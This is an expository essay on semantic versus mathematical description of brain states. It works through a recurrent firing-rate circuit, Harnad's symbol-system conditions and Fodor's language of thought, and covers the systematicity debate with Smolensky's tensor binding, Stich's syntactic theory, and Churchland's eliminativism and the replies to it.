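# Semantic and mathematical description in cognitive science and neuroscience

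## Two ways to describe the same brain activity

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists describe the inner states of people and animals in two ways. They describe a state semantically when they say what it is about, and therefore when it is accurate or mistaken. For example, neuroscientists write that cells in the hippocampus represent an animal's location, or that a patch of the fusiform gyrus represents faces. They describe a system mathematically when they write down variables, equations or a geometry for it without saying what its states are about. In the Hodgkin-Huxley model, for example, the nerve impulse follows from four coupled differential equations for a cell's voltage and membrane conductances.

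Researchers often use both kinds of description for the same cells. Whether a science of mind needs the semantic kind has long been disputed. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) recounts that in 1874 the Austrian psychologist Franz Brentano held that "direction toward an object" is what makes a phenomenon mental. On his view, a science that gave up semantic description would no longer be studying the mind.

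### One circuit, described twice

Take a group of nerve cells that excite one another and also receive a signal from light-sensitive cells in the eye. Let r be their firing rate in impulses per second (Hz), I the input from the eye, and w the strength of the excitation that the group feeds back to itself. A common simple model is

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + I

where τ is a time constant, say 10 milliseconds, that sets how quickly the rate responds. The first term on the right pulls the rate toward zero, the second adds back a fraction w of the current rate, and the third is the push from the eye. The rate stops changing when the right side equals zero, which happens at r = I/(1 − w). With w = 0.8 and I = 10 the circuit settles at 50 Hz. Cut w to 0.5 and it settles at 20.

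Abbott, Fusi and Miller, in *Theoretical Approaches to Neuroscience*, explain the amplification as a sum over rounds of feedback. The input alone would produce a rate of 10. Feedback from that activity adds 8, the next round adds 6.4, and so on, for a total of 50. Each round takes time, so the feedback that enlarges the response also slows it. The effective time constant is τ/(1 − w), or 50 milliseconds at w = 0.8 and 20 at w = 0.5. At w = 1 the feedback exactly cancels the decay, so the rate becomes a running total of the input and holds its value when the input ends. This is why modellers use values near 1 for memory circuits. Above 1 the rate keeps growing until the cells reach their limits, and all of these cases can be described without mentioning light.

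The semantic description is that the circuit holds the brightness of a light. Suppose I equals the brightness in some convenient unit. With w = 0.8, the rate is five times the brightness, so 50 Hz stands for a brightness of 10 and 20 Hz for a brightness of 4. If the feedback weakens to 0.5 while the light stays at 10, the rate falls to 20 Hz. On the semantic description, the circuit is now in error, because its state stands for a dim light while the light is bright. In the equation, 20 Hz is just another steady state. But nobody could have worked out from the semantic description that the rate would fall to 20 Hz rather than 30 Hz, or how long the fall would take.

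Whether the rate is in error depends on what content one assigns to it. If a dark filter is placed between the lamp and the eye, the rate is wrong as a representation of the lamp's brightness but right as a representation of the light that reaches the eye. When the lamp is switched off, the rate takes about 50 milliseconds to lose two thirds of its value. During that time it misrepresents the present brightness but may be a fair record of the recent past. The equation is the same in every case, and one cannot determine which content is correct by measuring r alone.

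Suppose the firing rate drives the muscle that narrows the pupil, so that weak feedback leaves the pupil too wide. A sceptic about semantic description can reply that if we add the muscle to the equations, we can derive the pupil's width without calling anything an error. This is true, but the equations still don't specify how wide the pupil should be. Much of the dispute is over whether science needs such a standard of correctness, and where it would come from.

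The equation does need another kind of interpretation, because someone has to say whether its symbol refers to a voltage or a firing rate before it describes cells at all. In *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) define a model as a structure together with its intended interpretation. Their example, τ dV/dt = −V + E, is nearly the same as the equation above, and they interpret it as describing the voltage V across the membrane of a passive cell. But an equation whose symbols refer to firing rates is still a mathematical description. It becomes part of a semantic description when someone adds that the firing rates themselves refer to something.

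### Vehicles, attractors and beliefs

Philosophers call a physical state that represents something a vehicle, and what it represents its content. In the circuit, a firing rate of 50 Hz is the vehicle and a brightness of 10 is the content. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Two of the machine's physical states cause it to enter a third. Under a suitable mapping from states to numbers, the first two stand for 2 and 3 and the third for 5. The mapping assigns the numbers, which play no part in causing the third state. Egan describes content as a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the state represents accurately. A state misrepresents when it fails to meet this condition, and Martínez lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the widely agreed requirements on any theory of representation.

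Mathematical descriptions often use a state space, which has one dimension for each variable, so that every point in it is a complete state of the system. The state space is a line for a circuit with one variable and a plane for two cells, whose activity over time traces a path across it. In *Recurrent Networks*, an MIT lecture, Fee works through a pair in which one cell excites itself and the other inhibits itself. If both receive an input of 10, with feedback of 0.5 for the first and −1 for the second, they settle at 20 and 5. When both start at zero, their rates climb equally fast at first, so the path starts along the diagonal. But the self-inhibiting cell has a time constant a quarter as long and soon levels off near 5. The path then bends and runs almost parallel to the first cell's axis until that cell reaches 20.

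*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. With the light steady at 10 and w = 0.8, the rate of 50 is an attractor. At 60, the right side of the equation is −2, so the rate falls back toward 50; at 40, the right side is +2, so the rate rises toward 50. Real circuits are noisier and never fully cut off from the rest of the brain, so Khona and Fiete look for activity that returns to a small set of states after a disturbance and then stays near them.

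The most familiar semantic descriptions come from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by their beliefs, desires and other attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical generalisation: someone who wants X, and believes that the best way to get X is to do Y, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. For example, a woman who wants to read and believes that the lamp switch is by the door will tend to walk to the door. Her belief *that the switch is by the door* is a propositional attitude, a mental state that one reports with a that-clause or its equivalent. If she hoped or feared that the switch was there, she would have a different attitude with the same content. In folk psychology, a belief has causes and effects, like the firing rate in the equation, and it also has a content that may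 be false.

### Three norms for judging a description

Three norms distinguish the ways a description of the brain can succeed. The first is fit, which is whether the description matches data that researchers have already collected. The second is prediction, which is whether it holds for cases that nobody used in building it. The third is intervention, which is whether it correctly describes what happens when someone sets a variable from outside, for instance by weakening a synapse or injecting a current. Kording, Blohm and colleagues (2020), in *Appreciating the variety of goals in computational neuroscience*, argue that many disputes over the merit of models arise because modellers have different goals, and they ask modellers to state their goals so that others can judge the work by them.

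An equation can easily fit existing data but fail to predict new data. Suppose a researcher records the circuit only under lights of brightness 0 to 10. The equation matches these recordings well, but for a brightness of 200 it predicts 1,000 Hz, which is faster than the cells can fire. Abbott and colleagues point out that a linear model is an approximation that holds over a certain range.

Prediction without intervention is less obvious, and the circuit provides an exact case. Set w = 0.8 and multiply both sides of the equation by five. The result is

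5τ dr/dt = −r + 5I

which reads naturally as a description of a different circuit, one with slower cells, a fivefold stronger input and no feedback at all. The two circuits give the same firing rate at every moment for every possible pattern of light, so no experiment with lamps will separate them. Now block the connections among the cells. The circuit with feedback drops from 50 Hz to 10, while in the circuit without feedback there is nothing to block and the rate stays at 50. A researcher who chose the wrong wiring would have fitted all the data and forecast every new light correctly, and would still be wrong about the effect of a drug that blocks those connections. The semantic description is no help, because a rate of 50 stands for a brightness of 10 in both circuits.

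In *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about simulated systems with two resting states. In their equation, an outside input u acts only through the product bu, where b is the system's sensitivity to the input. When u is zero, b has no effect, so two systems that differ only in b behave alike. But the same input pulse may push only one of them into its other resting state.

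The same researchers trained two identical small neural networks on 60 such systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on runs with random pulses, and then adapted each to 20 new systems. With only two to five data points per new system, the network trained on pulses was clearly better at predicting the response to a pulse absent from the adaptation data. In the one system they follow in detail, the network trained on undisturbed runs predicted nearly the same dynamics with the pulse as without it. Because that network was also worse at forecasting undisturbed behaviour, the simulation does not cleanly separate forecasting from predicting the effects of intervention, and the algebra is stronger evidence for treating the two norms separately.

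In living brains, the problem appears in a long-running argument over whether the slower waves of electrical activity help to cause behaviour or merely accompany the impulses of single cells. Both the waves and the impulses correlate with behaviour. *A Causal Formulation of Spike-Wave Duality* (Jalaldoust and Zabeh, 2025) stresses that no amount of observational data can settle the question on its own. An answer requires a suitable experiment or explicit assumptions about the causal structure.

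A model can also predict the effects of interventions fairly well while fitting the data poorly. The one-variable equation is far too simple to match recordings from real cortex in detail, but Abbott and colleagues expect its main lesson, that feedback excitation enlarges and slows a response, to hold in more realistic models. Someone who relied on the equation would correctly predict whether a weaker synapse raises or lowers the rate, though not necessarily by how much. Whether a model that meets all three norms also explains anything is a separate dispute.

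### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about semantic description tend to conflate three questions: whether folk psychology is true, whether brains contain representations of any kind, and whether scientists need semantic terms.

Folk psychology describes the mind in terms of beliefs, desires and the generalisations that connect them. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Churchland called this everyday conception "a radically false theory" that neuroscience would eventually displace. Others hold that talk of beliefs was never a theory of inner parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes "light-duty" readings, on which people who use folk psychology are not committed to inner states with the properties it mentions. On one such reading, folk psychology is a quick way to predict behaviour,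 and discoveries about the brain's wiring would do little to discredit it.

The question about representations is broader, since a representation need not be anything like a belief. The brightness circuit has no concepts or sentence-like structure, and it could not believe that the lamp is off or that somebody ought to turn it on, but its firing rate may still represent brightness. So one can consistently reject folk psychology and accept representations in the brain. Martínez divides the question about representations into what makes something a representation and what a given representation is about. Supporters of the dynamical hypothesis, the view that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, disagree about how far it allows for representation.

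The question about semantic terms is about scientific practice, and answering the other two questions does not settle it. In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond imagines finding an unfamiliar computer on a beach. To work out how it functions, one would probably describe its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its parts as logic gates, because the structure of logic is a good guide to the structure of the wiring. Richmond argues that neuroscientists similarly use the environment as a source of models for the brain, and that this helps them whether or not some special property of representation exists. On this account, a researcher who calls the circuit's 20 Hz under a bright light an error is marking it as a departure from the regularity they set out to model. The standard of correctness that the equations lacked then comes from the researcher's interests.

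Egan accepts that the brain contains real representational vehicles, but holds that the theory proper can explain a system's success without mentioning what they represent in the world. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) replies that in some areas of the field, this content contributes to explanations in its own right.

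## Semantic interpretability as a requirement on symbol systems

The disagreement about whether content belongs in neuroscience follows an older one about computers. From the 1960s to the early 1980s, most cognitive scientists modelled thinking as computation, meaning the manipulation of symbols according to rules. On the usual definition, a device is a symbol system only if somebody can systematically assign meanings to its states. If minds are symbol systems in this sense, studying them seems to require semantic description.

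The requirement comes from logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that logicians formalise reasoning by specifying a language's expressions by their shapes and giving rules that refer only to those shapes. One such rule allows anyone who has written "A & B" to write "A". A machine can apply this rule without access to meaning, but the rule is good only under some interpretations. If "&" means "and", the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood, but if "&" means "or", it does so whenever A is false and B is true. The machine therefore can't be said to reason well or badly unless its symbols have an interpretation.

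### Harnad's eight conditions

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, drew up a list of eight conditions in 1990, working from this logical tradition and from the cognitive scientists who had adopted it. A symbol system meets all of them:

1. It contains physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or states of a computer's memory.
2. It manipulates these tokens according to explicit rules.
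3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The manipulation depends only on the shapes of the tokens and not on their meanings.
5. It consists of combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are atomic.
7. Others are strings composed of simpler tokens.
8. The whole system is semantically interpretable, including its tokens, its rules and every manipulation it performs or could perform.

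Harnad illustrates the need for explicit rules with a thermostat that turns a furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70. An observer can describe the thermostat as following that rule, but the rule isn't stored anywhere inside it. By contrast, a controller could store the string "if below 70, furnace on" and consult it. The token "70" could also occur in a rule for a fan, which the same machinery would process. The thermostat only behaves in accordance with its rule, as almost anything can be said to do under some description. Harnad therefore holds that interpretability makes something symbolic only when combined with explicit rules, manipulation by shape and a systematic fit across the whole system.

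The brightness circuit fails this test even if its firing rate represents brightness, because the rate has no parts that could recombine into a different message. So a state may have a semantic description without being a symbol.

Opponents of the computational view also accept the interpretability requirement. Supporters of the dynamical hypothesis, who deny that people are digital computers, define a digital computer by four conditions. Its variables take discrete values, time passes in discrete steps, an algorithm specifies each transition in terms of those values, and its states and behaviour can be interpreted systematically. The fourth condition requires a domain, such as the numbers, and a correspondence between that domain and the system's discrete states under which the behaviour makes sense. This definition does not require stored rules, so it covers simple hardwired circuits that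 Harnad's list excludes.

### Voltages that add

Suppose a circuit has two pairs of input wires and three output wires, each at either 0 or 5 volts. On the usual reading, 5 volts is a 1 and 0 volts is a 0. The wires in each input pair are worth 2 and 1, and the output wires are worth 4, 2 and 1. The table gives this reading for four of the sixteen possible inputs, along with two alternatives. One alternative swaps the meanings of 0 and 5 volts on every wire. The other swaps only the values of the two wires in each input pair.

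| Input voltages | Output voltages | Usual reading | Voltages swapped | Input wires swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 5 and 5 0 | 0 5 5 | 1 and 2 give 3 | 2 and 1 give 4 | 2 and 1 give 3 |
| 0 5 and 0 5 | 0 5 0 | 1 and 1 give 2 | 2 and 2 give 5 | 2 and 2 give 2 |
| 5 0 and 5 0 | 5 0 0 | 2 and 2 give 4 | 1 and 1 give 3 | 1 and 1 give 4 |
| 5 5 and 0 5 | 5 0 0 | 3 and 1 give 4 | 0 and 2 give 3 | 3 and 2 give 4 |

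The usual interpretation makes the circuit an adder. Swapping which voltage means 0 and which means 1 also gives a sensible interpretation, since the output is then always the sum plus one. Swapping the place values of the input wires gives nonsense, at least as arithmetic, because 2 and 2 give 2 while 1 and 1 give 4.

We can measure how demanding the requirement is here by counting interpretations. Suppose both inputs use the same code. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 3 to the four input patterns, and 40,320 ways to assign 0 to 7 to the eight output patterns, which makes 967,680 combinations. Exactly two of them turn all sixteen cases into correct sums. One is the usual reading, and the other takes each input as three minus its usual value and each output as six minus its usual value. So very few interpretations work if we decide beforehand that the circuit has to add. But every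 one of the 967,680 defines some function from pairs of numbers to numbers, so they all work if we may choose the function afterwards.

### When interpretations come cheap

Hilary Putnam and John Searle are the philosophers best known for turning this freedom into an objection. A stone warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If its state at noon stands for "1 and 2" and its state a second later stands for "3", then under that mapping the stone has added. With a long enough series of states, one could match the stone to a run of any program. Goel (1991), in *Notationality and the Information Processing Mind*, puts Searle's version as a challenge. The content of a computer's states comes from the programmer, so why couldn't someone attribute content to any dynamical system, and what would that content explain?

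Part of the answer is that an interpretation has to hold for cases that never occur. The adder gives the right sum for all sixteen inputs under a mapping chosen in advance, but nobody can give the stone 3 and 1 and see what it does. The stone therefore fails Harnad's last condition, which covers possible manipulations as well as actual ones. The four-condition definition of a digital computer adds the causal constraint that transitions must happen because the states have the properties mentioned in the algorithm. The adder's voltages cause its output, whereas labelling one of the stone's states "3" has no effect on what the stone does.

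Goel argues that only a restricted class of physical systems can meet the requirements of computational information processing. This class is modelled on Nelson Goodman's theory of notations, in which characters must be distinct and unambiguous. Goel thinks this restriction defeats the charge that computational content is vacuous, but also leads cognitive science to substitute a good notation for genuine mental representation. Causal links can fix what a computer's states refer to inside the machine, but the programmer generally fixes what they refer to outside it.

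None of these constraints guarantees a unique interpretation. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst discusses a gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts does. The philosopher Mark Sprevak concludes from such cases that a computation's identity depends on what its states represent. Dewhurst concludes instead that the gate computes neither until an observer labels the voltages. On this mechanistic account, a computation consists of components that treat every instance of a given digit alike, and one can describe it fully without interpreting the digits.

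If the mechanistic account is right, computation does not require semantic interpretability, and a purely mathematical description is enough to identify a computation. But the account has an odd consequence. Suppose one machine adds with marbles and another with electrical signals. If their internal organisation differs, they perform different computations even when they always produce the same sum. Dewhurst accepts this and attributes our intuition that they perform the same computation to what we take the inputs and outputs to represent.

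Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, argues that proving an interpretation unique would not help, because the interpretation would still come from outside the system. He compares a symbol system to a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no language could follow its definitions forever without learning what any of them meant. He proposes connecting the elementary symbols to sensory capacities. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can then use the string "horse & stripes" to pick out a zebra the first time it meets one. A robot with the full range of human capacities would apply its symbol for cats to cats whether or not anyone interpreted the symbol.

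Grounding is a much stronger constraint than a consistent mapping, because the symbols have to fit the world as well as one another. It also means that errors can have practical consequences. In Harnad's example, foragers who mistake a toadstool for an edible mushroom get sick and revise their categories. But he doesn't equate grounding with meaning, and grants that a fully grounded robot might have no meanings of its own.

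### Fodor's language of thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor developed the idea that minds are symbol systems into a theory of belief. According to Fodor, people think in a mental language with its own words and sentences. To believe that the lamp switch is by the door is to have a sentence with that meaning in a certain functional role, which philosophers call the "belief box". To hope that it is by the door is to have the same sentence in a different role. The meaning of each sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they combine.

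Thinking, on this theory, is a causal sequence of such sentences. If a person has "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale" in the belief box, these cause "Moby Dick is a mammal" to be added. Fodor holds that the mechanism responds only to the shapes of the sentences, but that true beliefs tend to cause further true beliefs because the mechanism implements good rules of inference. He used this to explain how a physical object can be rational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the explanation convinced many researchers.

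Fodor is less strict than Harnad about explicit rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to Fodor's theory with the example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program said that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for beating the program, but nothing in the program stated it. Fodor answered that rules may be implicit in how a system operates, but the material they operate on, such as the positions of the pieces, must be explicit.

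The hypothesis still has supporters. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe it as a working hypothesis that competes with others, and allow that mental sentences may exist alongside maps and images. Some of the current evidence comes from experiments on reasoning without language. An experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows a child that one is empty. A child who picks the other cup may have reasoned "A or B, not A, so B", but may also just be avoiding the empty cup. A harder version uses two pairs of cups with one reward in each pair. If the experimenter shows that one cup is empty, its partner must hold a reward, while each cup in the other pair has only a 50% chance of holding one. Researchers still disagree about whether infants have a mental "not" by 12 months or acquire it at 17 to 19 months, and about whether the cup tasks require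 it.

### The systematicity argument

In the 1980s connectionists began to model cognition with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, with no stored sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied in 1988 with an argument that can be set out in five premises:

1. Mental representations exist, and a theory of cognition should account for them.
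2. It is a psychological law that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. An adequate theory must explain why this is a law, and not merely be compatible with it.
4. The only explanation is that both thoughts are mental sentences built from the same meaningful parts.
5. If a connectionist theory includes such sentences, it describes how a network implements a language of thought. If it doesn't, it leaves the law unexplained.

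They conclude that networks cannot replace the language of thought, though they may implement it.

To support the claim that thought is systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare knowing a language to memorising a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn predict, though they had not shown, that an animal that can be trained to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also be trained to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Porot and Mandelbaum point out that the human evidence comes mostly from language and introspection, neither of which is available for animals or infants. Critics such as Dennett think that Fodor and Pylyshyn greatly exaggerate how systematic thought is.

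Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that nothing about networks as such explains why all the minds we know of turned out systematic. Their argument allows that a network can behave systematically. Suppose a modeller can use one unit for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved". The two units have no more in common than either has with a unit for "has a handle", so the modeller could include both or only one.

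Paul Smolensky's reply was that a network can have structured representations without having a separate unit or group of units for each part. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, binds each item (the filler) to its role by multiplying their patterns of activity and then adds the results. Let John be the pattern (1, 2) and the girl (3, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1). Multiplying every number in a filler by every number in its role gives four numbers:

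John as lover: (1, 1, 2, 2)

the girl as loved: (3, −3, 1, −1)

sum: (4, −2, 3, 1)

These four activities represent John loving the girl, and swapping the fillers gives (4, 2, 3, −1) for the girl loving John. Multiplying each half of the pattern by the lover role, adding the products within that half and dividing by two recovers the lover. The first pattern gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John. The second gives (3, 1), the girl. Both thoughts use the same fillers, roles and operations, but no single unit or group of units is reserved for John. The method recovers every filler exactly, provided that the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

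Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern aren't present in it. The word "John" occurs whenever a sentence containing it does, but the pattern (1, 2) does not occur in (4, −2, 3, 1), and they argued that an absent part cannot cause anything. David Chalmers and others replied that networks can perform structure-sensitive operations on these combined patterns without first extracting the parts. Murat Aydede suggested that Smolensky's patterns might be another way for a brain to realise mental sentences.

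Smolensky's method shows that a fixed set of numerical operations can treat the two thoughts alike. It doesn't show that a network must use those operations, so it doesn't meet the demand for a law. The language of thought doesn't meet it on its own either. A symbol system whose grammar only allowed "John" to come first could represent John loving the girl but not the girl loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive systematicity from the assumption that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical category, and much of their explanation depends on that assumption. Large language models have renewed the dispute. As Porot and Mandelbaum describe it, the challenge is whether cognitive science needs a layer of symbols if networks can match the performance that was supposed to require one. They also note that a network might match that performance by implementing a language of thought.

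Fodor and Pylyshyn emphasise that both sides of this argument describe mental states semantically. Connectionists do so when they label the units of their networks by what each unit represents. The law of systematicity is a claim about the contents of thoughts, so a theorist who gives up representation entirely, as some connectionists do, has no such law to explain. That theorist still has to explain why people who respond sensibly to "John loves the girl" also respond sensibly to "the girl loves John".

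### Symbols without meanings

If the shapes of mental sentences cause every step of thinking, it is unclear what their meanings contribute. In a 1983 book, the philosopher Stephen Stich proposed that psychologists should keep the sentences and drop the meanings. *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011) restates this syntactic theory of mind. A psychologist specifies a class of abstract formulas, supposes that each person's brain states map to them, and uses formal relations among the formulas to state laws about the brain states. One law might be that, whatever P and Q mean, anyone whose beliefs map to "if P then Q" and "P" tends to acquire a belief that maps to "Q".

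Stich's theory also guards against trivial interpretations. A brain state has a syntactic form only if its causal interactions with other states mirror the formal relations among the formulas. In the version he calls "fat" syntax, its causal links with stimuli and behaviour must match as well. The mapping between brain states and formulas can differ from one brain to another.

His main argument for excluding content starts from the premise that psychological explanations should mention only properties that a person would share with an exact physical duplicate. Such a duplicate might live on a distant planet where "Eisenhower" names a different statesman. Both people say "Eisenhower played golf", but their beliefs are about different men, and one belief may be true and the other false. Duplicates therefore need not share the ordinary content of their beliefs, so psychological explanations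 should not mention it. Critics have attacked both steps. Fodor accepted them for the sake of a scientific psychology and suggested using "narrow" content instead. Narrow content is a function that gives the ordinary content of a thought for each environment the thinker might be in. Duplicates have the same function even when their beliefs are about different men.

Stich objects that narrow content groups together people whose minds work differently. If someone Helen Keller trusted told her that there was a fat cat in the room, she would believe it. Stich would form a belief with the same content if he were told the same thing. But many sights and sounds would give this belief to Stich and not to Keller, who was blind and deaf. The two beliefs have different causal roles and so different fat syntax, and Stich argues that a serious psychology needs these finer categories.

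Egan (1989) replied that content-based theories can capture the generalisations that Stich reserved for syntactic ones, and that they readily explain a large class of behavioural regularities that syntactic theories seem unable to explain. Keller's case suggests how this could happen. Suppose she and Stich both dislike cats. Each will tend to leave a room on learning that there is a cat in it. A psychologist who describes them by what they believe and want can cover both with one generalisation, but a psychologist who uses fat syntax needs two, because it assigns their beliefs to different types.

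Other critics deny that the shapes of symbols alone cause each step of reasoning. They hold that the meaning of a mental "and", for instance, influences how inferences with it proceed. But they still have to explain what the meaning contributes beyond the symbol's physical properties. The argument about generalisations doesn't depend on settling this. Even if shapes alone cause each step, people with different inner causes may behave alike because they believe the same thing.

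A syntactic theorist can reply by studying each person separately and working out how their brain states connect to sights, sounds and movements. For any one person, this might well give better predictions than talk of beliefs. But the theorist would have to do all of that work before predicting what a stranger will do, whereas knowing that a stranger dislikes cats and has just heard there is one in the room is usually enough to predict that they will leave.

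## The case for and against replacing folk psychology

The usual argument for keeping folk psychology is that people predict one another so well with it. Paul Churchland grants that this success is remarkable. But he thinks we should also judge a theory by what it fails to explain, whether it improves, and how well it fits with neighbouring sciences. He argues that folk psychology does badly on all three.

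### Churchland's argument

His 1981 argument can be set out in five premises:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, so it could turn out to be false.
2. It leaves much of mental life unexplained, including sleep, learning, memory and mental illness.
3. It has hardly improved in 25 centuries.
4. It does not connect with neuroscience or the other physical sciences, and nobody can yet see how it would.
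5. Any theory with these defects is a serious candidate for elimination.

Churchland concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination. He writes that he can insist on nothing stronger at this stage, and he does not rule out that neuroscientists will find states that match beliefs and desires. He often sounds bolder, and at one point he calls folk psychology "quite probably" false, but his premises support only the weaker claim.

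Scientists can replace a theory without giving up the things it was about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts light with demons. Physicists who identified light with electromagnetic radiation changed their account of light but never denied that it existed. But nothing in modern theories of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome corresponds to a demon. If eliminativists are right, the theory that replaces folk psychology will likewise contain nothing that corresponds to a belief.

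To support the first premise, Churchland compares everyday generalisations with the laws of physics. An object of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m, whatever the numbers are. Similarly, anyone who fears that p wants p not to be the case, whatever proposition p is. The first law relies on arithmetical relations between numbers and the second on logical relations between propositions. On this view, we know that other people have minds because that hypothesis predicts their behaviour better than its rivals. Introspection gives no independent support, because people apply the same theory when they look inward. Someone who feels certain of having beliefs may be mistaken, as the ancients were when they thought they could see the heavens turn every day.

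His list of unexplained phenomena also includes how people catch a ball on the run, how they see depth from flat images on the retina, and why they differ in intelligence. He thinks learning is especially hard for folk psychology to explain, because folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing propositional attitudes. An infant first has to learn how to form and use such attitudes, so this earlier learning can't consist of storing them.

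People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. In the last two or three thousand years they have restricted such explanations to humans and the higher animals, and Churchland thinks we explain behavior this way hardly better than Sophocles did. Meanwhile, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have grown into one connected account of the human body, which already explains parts of sensation and movement but so far does not include beliefs and desires.

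### Three possible successors

Churchland describes three ways in which folk psychology could disappear. In the first, neuroscientists discover that a person's cognitive state at any moment is a set of figurative "solids" in a four- or five-dimensional phase space (state space). Laws describe how the solids move, interact and change, and how they relate to the senses and muscles. Nobody can specify the solids exactly, but approximations predict behaviour very well in the short term. The theory also explains learning, mental illness and differences in intelligence. The language areas of the brain produce each confidently asserted sentence as a one-dimensional projection of one of these solids.

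Shadows illustrate why such a projection would be a poor basis for laws. A ball and an upright cylinder, lit from above, both cast round shadows, but a gentle push sends the ball rolling and leaves the cylinder standing. Someone who saw only the shadows would learn something true about the objects but could not predict how each would respond to a push. Similarly, two people might assert the same sentence while in different states that lead them to act differently. Sentences would still carry enough information for people to communicate, but the states that folk psychology describes would not obey laws.

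The solids are a mathematical description, and Churchland does not say in this scenario whether they are about anything. His main target is the idea that cognitive states have the form and content of sentences. In his later work, he describes brain states as vectors that represent the world.

In the second scenario, scientists find that the brain structures used for language can support a much richer system of communication. People learn a new system of this kind. Its strings, which he calls "übersatzen", are neither true nor false and do not entail one another. Within two generations everyone uses the system, and people explain one another by their attitudes to übersatzen rather than to propositions.

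Churchland's third scenario starts from the cable of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. At only one bit per second per fibre, the cable would carry 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. Churchland imagines implants that join separate brains in a similar way, so that people coordinate without language. Since the two hemispheres appear to learn to use their connection, he infers that people could learn to use such a link. But the figures measure how much information could pass between two brains, and the recipient would still have to make sense of it.

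Churchland admits that the scenarios lack substance. He offers them to make elimination easier to imagine, and they are not evidence that it will happen.

### A theory, a practice or a simulation

Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle reject the first premise. They point out that people talk about beliefs and desires for many purposes besides explanation. For instance, someone who says "I believe you promised to be home by six" is usually complaining. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, compare folk psychology to a collection of technologies. They allow that something else might replace it, but expect people to replace it as they replace tools, not as scientists reject theories.

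Supporters of the simulation theory also deny that we predict people's behavior by applying a theory. They think we use our own decision-making as a model. To predict what a stranger who dislikes cats will do on hearing that there is one in the room, I pretend to be in the stranger's position and see what I would decide. They cite the finding that three-year-olds have trouble attributing false beliefs, which suggests that young children attribute their own knowledge to other people. Their opponents reply that children seem to attribute beliefs to themselves in the same way as to others, and that they go through stages that look like those of learning a theory.

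Eliminativism does not require folk psychology to be a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it needs only two claims, that our concept of belief sets requirements for what counts as a belief and that nothing comes close to meeting them. Cherubs, for example, do not belong to any scientific theory, but that is no reason to think they exist. However, if folk psychology isn't a theory, the complaints that it explains too little and has stopped improving are much weaker, and the case for eliminativism depends almost entirely on what the concept of belief requires.

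On one reading, folk psychology requires each belief to be a separate inner state that causes behaviour on its own. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that some connectionist networks have no such states, because they spread all their stored information over the same connections. If such networks turned out to be good models of human memory, people would have no beliefs in this sense. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, instead defends a "minimalist" reading of folk psychology, which she argues fits the evidence on how ordinary people understand belief and is compatible with radical developments in cognitive science. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* also rejects the picture of a "belief box".

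### What folk psychology should explain

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, see no reason why a theory of ordinary human action should also explain sleep or muscular coordination. Scientists often misjudge in advance what a theory ought to cover. People once held optics back by expecting its theories to explain facts that belong to the physiology and psychology of vision. Eighteenth-century critics complained that Lavoisier's theory of chemical compounds did not explain why metals shine.

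This reply works well for sleep and for catching a ball. It is less convincing for memory and learning, because folk psychology constantly explains what people do by what they remember or have learned. For these cases, Horgan and Woodward point out that psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning from concepts that closely resemble belief and desire, and that some of these theories have made surprising predictions that experiments confirmed. Rejecting these theories because folk psychology has stagnated would be like rejecting the physics of forces because everyday notions of pushing and pulling have not improved.

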